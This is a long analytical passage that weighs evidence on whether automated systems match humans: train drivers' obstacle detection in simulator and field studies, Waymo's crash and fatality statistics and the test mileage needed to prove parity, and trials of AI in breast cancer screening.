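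It is also unclear how much professional skill the task required. In *When Something Is in the Way*, Wasle, Goralzik and colleagues (2023) compared the DLR drivers with about 70 people who were not train drivers and who watched videos of the cubes online. The drivers' median reaction time was 4.91 seconds for a small cube and 1.45 for a large one, compared with 4.33 and 1.53 for the online group. The online group had no train to drive, which probably helped them. But years of experience also made little difference among the drivers. Spotting a coloured cube may depend mostly on eyesight, whereas experienced drivers on a familiar route also know where to expect trouble.

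### What the reaction times leave out

The drivers knew that cubes would appear, and they met 17 or 18 in less than an hour and a half of driving, always on straight and nearly level track with a clear view. The researchers told them that they would not hit anything and did not need to brake. On a real seven-hour shift, a driver may meet no obstacles, and people are more likely to overlook things that rarely appear. Drivers on a real shift must also decide whether an object is dangerous, which takes time.

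Most of these conditions made the drivers' results better than they would be in service. For a regulator, this is the safer error, because a machine that matched alert drivers would probably outperform tired ones. However, the comparison would cover only seeing plain cubes on straight track.

Tagiew and Balaji note that neither the project report nor the cleaned dataset includes the number of cubes the drivers missed, so the data also provide no miss rate. If every driver had met every planned cube and reacted to it, the dataset would contain 756 reactions, 45 more than it does. Not all of those 45 are misses. At DLR, each of the eight cubes on the PZB route has exactly 23 reactions recorded for 25 drivers, which looks more like two lost recordings than a series of missed cubes.

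Before their analysis, Wasle and colleagues also removed any button press made when no cube was present, so the published reactions include no false alarms. An evaluator therefore cannot use them to calculate the drivers' sensitivity or false-alarm rate, and a driver who reacted to every shadow would seem very quick.

Reaction times can be used to approximate a miss rate if there is a deadline for reacting. If a train has to start braking within six seconds, a driver who needs seven has in effect missed the obstacle. In *Train Driver Visual Performance*, Cogan and Milius used the Berlin experiment to estimate the probability that a driver had not yet reacted by a given time. That estimate will be too low if the data omit drivers who never reacted.

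### Detection distances on real track

Field experiments avoid the problem of how large a simulated object looks. Tagiew and Balaji collected results from several countries, including these median distances from German trials:

| Object | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a safety jacket | 400 m | Under 60 m |
| Passenger car | 300 m | Under 60 m |
| Person without a safety jacket | 240 m | Under 60 m |

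Drivers in the simulators did much better, typically reacting at least 580 metres before the cube in every condition, even when it was only 90 cm high. That suggests the simulators overstated drivers' performance, but other field results are closer to the simulator results. In another German trial, drivers saw a rectangle of 0.4 square metres by day from more than 750 metres away when it contrasted well with its background, and from 240 metres when it did not. At night they saw the contrasting rectangle from only 60 metres.

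Detection distances also vary for the same object. In Russian trials in good visibility, drivers detected an adult-sized target from 323 metres on average, but the distances ranged from 147 to 600 metres. A regulator who sets a standard for detecting "a person" would therefore have to specify the clothing, the background and the light, and decide whether the machine must match the drivers' average distance or their best.

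Japanese accident statistics give far shorter distances, with a median of 60 metres for trees and 30 metres for fallen rocks. These statistics leave out drivers who saw the obstacle early enough to stop.

### How many collisions drivers avoid

Lahneche, Haag and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing Railway Accidents*, tried to account for the drivers who stopped in time. A European railway operator gave them a list of 921 accidents in one region from January 2022 to January 2024, of which 611 had usable locations. The operator had no list of avoided collisions, so the researchers had to infer the number.

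They assumed that obstacles appear equally often in all conditions, and that drivers can never stop in time at night or in a curve. The accident rate in those conditions then equals the rate at which obstacles appear. Trains did 41.55% of their running in daylight on straight track but had only 33.72% of their accidents there. The share of collisions that drivers avoided in good visibility is therefore

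1 − (33.72 ÷ 41.55) / (66.28 ÷ 58.45) ≈ 28%

with a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 40%. The researchers multiplied 28% by the 41.55% of running in good visibility to get 12% for all conditions. The lower figure is not a separate measurement, since they had already assumed that drivers avoid nothing at night or in curves.

Both assumptions are doubtful. The researchers treated track as curved if its radius was below about 10 kilometres. Over 650 metres, such a curve takes the track only about 5 metres to one side of the driver's line of sight, which would not hide an obstacle in open country. If drivers avoid 10% of collisions at night and in curves, the same accident data imply that they avoid 36% in good visibility and 21% overall. But if obstacles are about 40% more common at night and in curves, the data are consistent with drivers avoiding no collisions at all. Wild animals were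 among the most frequent obstacles on the list, and many are more active after dark.

These percentages measure whether drivers stopped in time, not whether they saw the obstacle. A driver who spots a fallen tree 240 metres away, brakes at once and hits it at half speed counts as a failure. The target for machines can therefore be very easy or very hard, depending on which study a company uses. With the accident study, it could claim parity with human drivers for a train that stopped in time for one obstacle in eight. With ATO-Sense, it would need a machine that detected a child-sized cube from almost 600 metres.

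### When seeing sooner helps

Tagiew considers a train travelling at 130 km/h towards a car stuck on the track. If the train brakes at 1 m/s², it needs v²/2a, or 652 metres, to stop. People in the car can hear the horn from up to 350 metres away. The table applies his formulas to different detection distances, assuming that the driver brakes and sounds the horn immediately.

| Distance at which the driver sees the car | Speed at impact | Warning time for people in the car |
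|---|---|---|
| 60 m (the upper limit for a car at night) | 124 km/h | 1.7 seconds |
| 300 m (the median for a car by day) | 96 km/h | 9.6 seconds |
| 500 m | 63 km/h | 14.3 seconds |
| More than 652 m | No collision | Not needed |

A typical train driver hits the car even in daylight. A machine that detected it at 500 metres would also hit it, but at a lower speed, and the people inside would have almost five more seconds to get out. Both would count as failures in the accident study. Detecting the car 200 metres sooner might not help someone trapped inside, since the German standard that Tagiew cites treats a crash above 40 km/h as fatal to the car's driver. The machine would have to detect the car from about 590 metres to slow the train below that speed before impact.

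On a line where trains run at 80 km/h, the stopping distance is only 247 metres. By day, a driver who sees the car at 300 metres stops in time, so a machine that sees it at 500 metres prevents no further collisions. At night, a driver who sees the car at 60 metres would hit it at about 70 km/h, while a machine that could see it at 250 metres would stop in time. On slower lines like this one, better detection would therefore help most at night, but ATO-Sense did not compare how drivers performed in light and darkness.

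A machine that sees further by reacting to fainter signs will also make more false emergency stops. On many trains, nobody can cancel an emergency stop once it has begun, and each one delays other trains and can damage the vehicle. Tagiew cites an earlier German project that suggested a limit of one false emergency stop per 10,000 hours. Without a false-alarm rate for drivers, a regulator cannot tell whether that limit is stricter than current practice.

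### Measurements that would settle the matter

The easiest step would be to go back to the raw ATO-Sense recordings, as Tagiew and Balaji suggest, and count the cubes that drivers missed. Someone could count the false alarms at the same time. Even if drivers missed none, 711 reactions could only show that the miss rate was probably below about 0.4%, and only for drivers who expected cubes.

A better simulator study would keep drivers at work for a full shift and show them one or two obstacles without warning, some at night or on curves. Each driver would provide very few results, so the study would need hundreds of drivers. Researchers could then compare the detection distances with those from alert drivers and work out how much expecting an obstacle had helped them. They would also need to place the same objects on a real test track to check that drivers see them from the same distance as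 in the simulator.

Cameras on trains in ordinary service could provide the missing record of avoided collisions. The region in the accident study had roughly one recorded accident for every 870 hours of running, if its trains ran as much as Lahneche and colleagues assumed. At that rate, 20 trains with cameras would encounter about 100 obstacles in a year and a half. If drivers avoided 12% of those collisions, researchers could estimate the true share to within about six percentage points. The recordings would also show when each obstacle came into view and when the driver braked or sounded the horn. Researchers could then tell whether a collision happened because the driver saw the obstacle late or because the train needed a long distance to stop.

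Engineers could then run a machine on the same recordings and compare its detection distances and false alarms with the drivers'. They would have to review the footage independently, because a list of obstacles based only on the drivers' reactions would leave out everything the drivers missed. DLR's *ATO application scenarios* describes a project that is developing a method for the wider tests, which would put automated trains through a systematic range of situations. The project is due to end in April 2027, and the researchers do not expect to produce final test cases.

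## What the road record shows, and how many miles proof takes

For cars, researchers have mostly counted crashes instead of measuring what drivers see. Crash counts come from ordinary driving, unlike the simulator results for train drivers, but a crash depends on speed, braking and other people as well as on perception. The counts now cover enough miles to show that one company's driverless cars crash less often than the average human driver. It is harder to say how those cars compare with competent drivers, or whether they cause fewer deaths.

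### The insurers' study

The best outside evidence comes from IIHS, the American insurers' institute. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four urban areas from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars covered about 50 million miles and people drove about 222 billion. The study left out freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use. Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, a rate 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers.

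The result depends on which crashes count. Operators had to report almost any contact to the federal regulator, while human crash records include only crashes reported to the police. The researchers merged 1,692 reports from all operators into 977 incidents. They dropped about a quarter because the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or the event was not a crash. For each of the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. They always counted a crash if an airbag deployed, but usually not if someone only complained of pain and then left the scene. They kept 159 crashes, including doubtful ones, and 64 of these involved a driverless Waymo.

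Other choices would have given very different answers:

| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| Clearly or possibly reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Every reported crash on a public road | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |

The last row is an unfair comparison because people rarely call the police about a scratched bumper. For Waymo to be no better than human drivers, the researchers would have to have wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 crashes they left out. Their check suggests a much smaller error. Their percentages imply that police were involved in roughly 180 of the 736 crashes, slightly more than the 159 they kept. Raising Waymo's count in proportion would reduce its advantage from 68% to 64%.

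The crash descriptions may still be biased, because the operators write them. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to read them. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7. Jang thinks the operators' framing influenced the model's output. The IIHS researchers read the same kind of text and could have made the same mistake, although they counted any crash with an airbag deployment, regardless of its description.

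The results also varied by city:

| Urban area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin figure is almost meaningless, because two crashes in 555,000 miles are consistent with a true rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate.

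The human crash rate for San Francisco includes Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo drove mainly in the dense city, which biases the comparison against Waymo. Waymo (2025) also notes that California police data omit many crashes that only damage property. But these omissions should lower the human rate in Los Angeles too, so they can't explain the difference between the two cities. For crashes with injuries, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was about 76% lower than the human rate, much closer to the results elsewhere.

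Waymo's crash rate is between 25% and 40% of the human rate (95% confidence interval), a difference too large to be chance. Edelstein (2026), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Crash Less Often Than Human Drivers*, objects that 64 crashes are not a very big dataset. That objection holds for subgroups, but not for the overall difference.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's published comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five areas up to June 2026. The expected numbers below are for average human drivers driving the same distance in the same places.

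| Type of crash | Expected | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |

A fleet could reduce total harm while endangering one group, such as cyclists. The IIHS researchers found only three crashes between driverless Waymos and cyclists. The resulting crash rate was 19% above the human rate, but it is far too uncertain to interpret. Waymo's longer record suggests that cyclists have benefited about as much as everyone else.

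Waymo has an interest in the result, but outsiders can check much of it. The crash counts come from legally required reports, and Waymo publishes the data behind its calculations. Its method has also passed peer review. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and reported injury crash rates lower than the human benchmarks by 96% at intersections, 92% for pedestrians and 82% for cyclists.

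The count of serious injuries is less certain, because Waymo confirms them from police reports and lists a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. But even ten serious crashes instead of three would be 83% below the expected number.

Insurance claims offer a different check, because an insurer normally pays a liability claim only if its customer was at least partly responsible. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re examined 25.3 million driverless miles. Human Progress, a website that quotes Waymo's summary, reports nine property-damage claims, compared with 78 expected from human drivers, and two injury claims, compared with 26 expected. Both injury claims were still open.

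Part of that advantage could come from driving newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) also gives a comparison between Waymo and recent models with modern driver assistance. Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, each two percentage points less than in the comparison with all cars. This largely answers Koopman and Widen's concern that a new fleet may get credit for its emergency brakes, at least for this company and these claims.

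### Empty cars, unreported crashes and different routes

Critics point out that a driverless car often has nobody in it to injure. Thirty-one of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS crashes were empty. Jang calculates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference in how often a crash injures someone. That figure doesn't account for Waymo also having fewer crashes per mile.

The IIHS data allow a rough correction. Of the 33 occupied cars, 15 were in crashes with an injury or an unknown outcome. If the empty cars had crashed with the same consequences, Waymo would have had about 29 such crashes instead of 21, and its rate would be 66% below the human rate instead of 75%. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by 82%.

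Under-reporting mostly makes human drivers look safer than they are in police data, because Americans fail to report about a third of crashes with injuries. Waymo corrects for this by raising the human injury rate by almost half. The correction is a national estimate, so it may be wrong for a particular city. Without the correction, the reduction in crashes with injuries would be about 74% instead of 82%.

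Differences in routes are harder to correct. Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which raises the human benchmark a great deal. Its benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure for the wider region is about 1.3. Under-reporting explains only a small part of that gap. Without any of Waymo's adjustments, its overall injury rate of 0.67 is still about 55% lower than the IIHS average of 1.49 for human drivers, though the years and cities don't quite match.

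Neither comparison adjusts for the time of day or includes much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance. A regulator in a snowy or rural area would therefore need separate evidence.

### Crashes from behind

In most of Waymo's serious crashes, another vehicle drives into the Waymo. The Understanding AI article *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 driverless crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved an injury or a deployed airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light.

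A car that brakes without good reason can cause rear-end crashes even though the other driver gets the blame. There is some evidence of this, as one Waymo stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed, which would be a false alarm by its perception system. But if sudden braking were a major cause of these crashes, Waymo should be hit from behind more often than human drivers are. The IIHS researchers estimate that Waymo is hit from behind 40% less often, although the uncertainty range barely includes no difference.

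Jang compares how often cars strike and are struck in rear-end crashes. When two human drivers collide this way, one strikes and the other is struck, so the ratio among human drivers is one to one. Automated cars struck another vehicle only about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. This is strong evidence that they rarely fail to stop for the vehicle in front, but it provides little information about rarer objects, where perception is most likely to fail.

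Crash counts also leave out some harm. In October 2025, a Waymo strayed onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in a live lane. A car steering around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched its car, so it would exclude this one. Human crash records have the same limit, but a fleet that often stops in odd places could have more of its harm left out.

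### One company, compared with the average driver

None of this shows that driverless cars in general are safer than people. Most companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates, and those rates can differ widely. In an earlier comparison in San Francisco, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) reported 14.1 crashes per million miles for driverless Waymos, 15.5 for Uber's human drivers and about 60 for Cruise's driverless cars. Approving Cruise on the basis of Waymo's record would therefore have been a serious mistake.

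The data still have large gaps. According to Understanding AI, Tesla removes almost all the important details from its crash reports, and China does not publish crash data for Apollo Go, which claims more than 118 million driverless miles.

The human benchmark is also mostly the average driver, not the competent or attentive driver described in road law. Teoh and colleagues say that a crash rate below that average does not make a system "safe". Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for attentive, unimpaired drivers because it lacks data on how many miles they drive.

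In the IIHS result, Waymo's crash rate was 32% of the average driver's, and at most about 40% allowing for chance. Competent drivers would therefore have to crash less than 40% as often as average drivers before the result left any real doubt that Waymo crashes less often than they do. In the earlier invented example, competent drivers crashed 67% as often as average ones, so Waymo's rate would have been about half theirs.

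There is also a little direct evidence. Trained staff who drove Waymo's cars by hand for 14.4 million miles had 0.55 injury claims per million miles, about half the rate of ordinary drivers. The driverless cars in the later insurance study had about 0.08 per million miles. These rates are based on roughly eight claims for the staff and two for the driverless cars, and the two groups made different trips, so I would treat the results as encouraging but not as proof that Waymo meets the legal standard.

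### How many miles without a death

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, and a record with no crashes of a rare kind can be weak evidence of safety. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in both Atlanta and Los Angeles, meaning it had none in either city. Human drivers would have had about two over the same distance in Atlanta, so a fleet no safer than they are would have about a 15% chance of having none. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten, so that chance is less than one in 10,000.

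The same reasoning gives the length of a test. If fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the probability of having none in n miles is e^(−rn). The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) derives the same rule for German roads. A common figure for the United States is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, at the low end of the range of 1.1 to 1.4 that *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives for the period since 2014. Dividing 3 by the 1.09 rate gives about 275 million miles without a death.

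This is a demanding test of parity, because a fleet that exactly matched human drivers would fail it 95% of the time.

| True death rate, compared with human drivers | Chance of no deaths in 275 million miles |
|---|---|
| The same | 5% |
| Half | 22% |
| One tenth | 74% |

A fleet would have to drive 2.75 billion miles without a death to show that it was ten times safer than human drivers, the standard some campaigners want. Waymo (2026) says it drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, showing that a fleet was as safe as human drivers would take about 16 months, and showing that it was ten times safer would take about 13 years.

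### Waymo's fatal crashes

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost exactly the required distance, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man, according to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. That September, a motorcyclist died after he ran into the back of a turning Waymo and another car hit him. A third death happened after the June cut-off and outside the five areas. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a car in Dallas threw a man into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

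None of these accounts suggests that the Waymo caused the death. But the human rate also includes crashes in which the driver did nothing wrong, so leaving out such crashes only for Waymo would be unfair.

With two fatal crashes, the upper bound is about 6.3/n instead of 3/n, or 2.3 per 100 million miles. That is well above 1.09, and bringing it down to that level would take a total of about 580 million miles with no further deaths.

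However, 1.09 is the wrong benchmark because it counts deaths, whereas the Waymo figure of two counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes, and one fatal crash often involves several vehicles. In the IIHS data, 4,895 human drivers were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, about six human drivers would have been in fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. The chance of two or fewer would be about 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

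Waymo's record on deaths is promising but inconclusive, and Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo had three serious-injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, which puts the upper bound on its rate about 86% below the human rate.

All these calculations treat the fleet as one unchanging driver. Waymo changes its software and adds cities far more often than every 16 months, so the record is an average over many versions. Strictly, the mileage count would have to restart from zero with each new version. A regulator who accepts the old miles as evidence is assuming that the updates have not made the cars worse.

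### When a second sensor shortens the test

Engineers could avoid much of this driving by testing parts of the system separately. Suppose a car has two pedestrian detectors, either of which can stop it alone, and together they must miss no more than one pedestrian in a million. Showing this by testing the pair together takes about 3 million encounters without a miss. If their errors are independent, each detector can miss up to one in 1,000, since 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 is one in a million. Showing that each meets this limit would take about 3,700 encounters per detector, again without a miss.

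The saving almost disappears if the detectors tend to fail on the same pedestrians. Gottschalk and colleagues show that if each misses with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ, both miss with a probability of about ρp + p². For two detectors that each miss one in 1,000:

| Correlation between errors | Pedestrians missed by both, per million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.6 | About 600 |

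If the two systems' errors have a correlation of just 0.01, the pair misses 11 times as many pedestrians as allowed. In experiments with pairs of small neural networks trained to recognise handwritten letters and everyday objects, the correlations were about 0.7. Giving each network different training data reduced them only to about 0.6, and changing the design of one network made almost no difference. Copies of one system share even more errors than these pairs did.

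A camera and a radar differ more from each other than two networks processing the same image do, so their errors may be less correlated. But an engineer would have to prove that the correlation is low enough, and the researchers calculate that this takes roughly as much data as testing the whole system directly. Redundancy can still make a car safer, but it shortens the test only if engineers already have good reason to believe the errors are independent.

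### From deaths to missed objects

The death rate can be turned into a target for perception, but only with several assumptions. At an average of 50 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per driving hour. Suppose a driver makes ten critical decisions an hour, meaning moments when failing to see something would kill one person. If every road death came from such a failure, matching human drivers would allow one fatal miss in about 18 million decisions:

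10 ÷ (5.5 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 18 million

Each assumption can change the answer considerably.

| Assumption changed | Misses allowed |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 18 million |
| Average speed is 30 mph | 1 in 31 million |
| There are 100 critical decisions an hour | 1 in 180 million |
| Perception may cause only a tenth of deaths | 1 in 180 million |
| Only one miss in 100 kills someone | 1 in 180,000 |

Nobody has measured the number of critical decisions, so the target could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. It also isn't a measured human miss rate, since many people die because a driver was speeding or drunk, not because an attentive driver overlooked something. A careful driver may therefore do much better than one in 18 million.

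The test is just as long when counted in decisions. By the same 3/n rule, proving a rate of one fatal miss in 18 million critical decisions takes about 55 million such decisions without a fatal miss. At ten decisions an hour and 50 mph, that is again about 275 million miles.

No one can infer Waymo's miss rate from its crash rate, since cars that never drink or speed could crash less than people do while seeing less well. Waymo's mistakes also often cause no harm. AI Incident Database's *Waymo Driver* lists 13 Waymos that entered closed freeway construction zones in April and May 2026 after failing to recognise the closures. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports the recall that followed. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, so even a crash in one of those zones would not have affected it.

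Testing the perception system on stored images would measure misses directly, but the images would have to represent real driving. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that image collections are almost never representative, because people gather whatever is easy to find. They calculate that with a correlation of only about 0.1 between an image's chance of being in the test and the software's accuracy on it, testing half of all possible images would be no more informative than testing 100 chosen at random.

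They accept that random samples are sometimes possible. A hospital could test software on every X-ray it takes in a year, although the result might not apply to another hospital. But nobody has a complete list of everything a car might meet.

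## AI and radiologists compared in breast cancer screening

Researchers in breast screening have an easier problem because they know in advance what they are looking for and can test software on every woman who attends a clinic. They disagree about whether software that matches radiologists on stored images also matches them in practice.

A screening mammogram is an X-ray of the breasts, usually of a woman with no symptoms. In many European programmes two radiologists read each one independently (double reading), while American clinics normally use one reader. If the readers find something suspicious, they may recall the woman for more tests. Roughly five to ten of every 1,000 women screened turn out to have cancer.

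### From stored images to the clinic

The cheapest design is a reader study. Researchers collect old mammograms with known outcomes, ask a group of radiologists to read them, and run the software on the same images. They usually include a much higher proportion of cancers than a clinic would see, because otherwise the radiologists would have to read thousands of scans to see a handful of cancers. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, 85 of the 220 women had cancer, compared with the one or two expected in a normal screening session of that size.

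Software tends to outperform radiologists in reader studies. *ESR Essentials*, practice advice from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review of 16 studies that compared the two by area under the ROC curve, the chance that a reader scores a random cancer as more suspicious than a random healthy scan. In reader studies of ordinary mammograms, the software averaged 0.87 and the radiologists 0.81. When researchers instead compared the software with radiologists' original decisions on unselected screening patients, the two performed about equally well.

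The radiologists may perform differently in a laboratory than in the clinic, whereas software with a fixed threshold applies the same cutoff in both. Readers in a laboratory know that their answers will not affect any patient, and they may change how readily they flag a scan if they notice that cancer is common in the test set.

Testing AI on every scan from a clinic avoids an artificial mix of cases, but other problems remain. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers ran Google's software on 115,973 stored mammograms from five British screening services. Its sensitivity was 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first radiologist, and its specificity was 94.3%, against 95.2%. They then ran it in the background at 12 working sites, where the new data differed enough from the stored data that the software's threshold needed resetting.

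Some scans never reach the AI software. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* covers 17,421 women who attended screening in Aberdeen, Scotland, in 2023. An old coding error kept the images of 4,992 women from the software, and the software's exclusion rules removed another 1,260 women. The final analysis included 10,889 women, fewer than two thirds of those who attended. Among them, the software helped to find 11 cancers in addition to the 106 that routine screening found. A test on stored images would not have revealed how often the software could not be used.

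### Three readers for the same women

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes ScreenTrustCAD, a paired study of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and an AI program read every mammogram as it arrived, without seeing one another's answers. If any of the three flagged a scan, two radiologists discussed it with the AI's marks visible and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then work out how each combination of first readers would have performed.

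| First readers | Scans flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| AI and one radiologist | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

AI alone found almost as many cancers as two radiologists, with about half as many recalls. It missed 23 cancers that at least one radiologist had flagged, but found 19 that both radiologists had missed.

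This is the most direct of these comparisons between AI and radiologists, and the radiologists had a median of 17 years' experience. But the AI worked alone only for the first reading. Radiologists still made every recall decision, and no woman's care depended on the AI alone.

The discussions may also have distorted the result. When only the AI had flagged a scan, the radiologists knew that two colleagues had seen nothing wrong. They recalled 87 of these 1,898 women, and 19 of the 87 (22%) had cancer, compared with 15% of the women recalled under double reading. The higher rate suggests that they dismissed the AI's flags too readily. Dembrower and colleagues think this made the AI look worse at finding cancer than it was. It probably also made the AI look better at avoiding recalls, because radiologists who didn't know their colleagues' opinions would presumably recall more of the women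 it flagged.

### How much worse still counts as "not worse"

ScreenTrustCAD tested for non-inferiority with a 15% margin, so for every 250 cancers that two radiologists found, a new arrangement had to find at least 213.

The AI alone found 246 cancers, a ratio of 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). The lower end corresponds to about 233 cancers. Since 0.93 is above the limit of 0.85, the AI passed. With a 5% margin, the limit would have been 0.95 and the AI would have failed on the same data.

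The choice of margin therefore matters as much as the result. Dembrower and colleagues based theirs on an earlier finding that the least sensitive quarter of radiologists had 15% lower sensitivity than the most sensitive quarter. By this reasoning, a loss is tolerable if it is no larger than the existing difference between weak and strong radiologists. But replacing all of a clinic's strongest radiologists with its weakest would alarm patients, even if all the replacements were qualified. Losses can also accumulate. If one program found 85% as many cancers as the original radiologists, and a second program had to find only 85% as many as the first, the second could pass while finding 72% as many as the radiologists.

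### MASAI: one radiologist with AI, or two without

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. Half had standard double reading. For the other half, AI software scored each scan from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. This reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

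The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, meaning those diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

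The ratio of the interval cancer rates is 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided to tolerate up to 20% more interval cancers, and AI-supported reading passed narrowly because the top of the interval fell just below the limit of 1.20. The 12% fall could easily be due to chance, and the data are also consistent with an 18% rise. If the two methods had the same true interval cancer rate, a trial with this many interval cancers would have about a one in four chance of passing. The evidence for higher sensitivity is firmer, since a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the methods were equally sensitive.

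MASAI compared readings by two radiologists with a workflow that combined radiologists and AI software. It is good evidence that one radiologist with this software can replace two on most scans in a programme like Sweden's. A radiologist read every scan in both groups, so the trial does not show that AI alone equals a radiologist. It also cannot separate the benefit of sorting the scans from the benefit of marking suspicious areas.

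A radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) notes that the trial, MASAI, tested one AI system on one type of machine, with radiologists of moderate to high experience. Updating the AI system could also change the result. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, while a newer version gave it to 93.5%. A clinic that installed the newer version would therefore send a slightly different set of scans to two readers.

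### Clearing scans without a radiologist

The Spanish AITIC study went further than MASAI by letting software clear the scans it rated low risk, with no human reading. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The study compared this strategy with ordinary double reading of the same scans. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports results for 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024.

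| | AI strategy | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' workload | 63.6% lower | – |
| Cancers found, per 1,000 women | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Women recalled | 5.5% | 4.8% |

These figures imply about seven more recalls, including about six false alarms, for each additional cancer detected. Even people who consider a missed cancer only ten times as bad as a false alarm, roughly the ratio from the British survey by Dennison and colleagues, should accept that tradeoff. The improvement came from ordinary mammograms. Both rates stayed about the same for tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a layered image.

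However, radiologists reading with AI support must have found all the additional cancers, because the AI detects no cancer when it clears a scan. Measuring how well the AI works alone requires counting the cancers it cleared by mistake, some of which a higher overall detection rate could hide.

An American study suggests how large that number might be. Allegretto's *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* describes how Emily Ambinder and colleagues at Johns Hopkins Medicine introduced a similar version of the same software in clinics where one radiologist reads each scan. The software rated 61.3% of 24,520 scans as low risk. The radiologists still read those scans and found eight of the 171 cancers among them. To find those eight, they recalled 8.5% of the low-risk women, or about 1,280.

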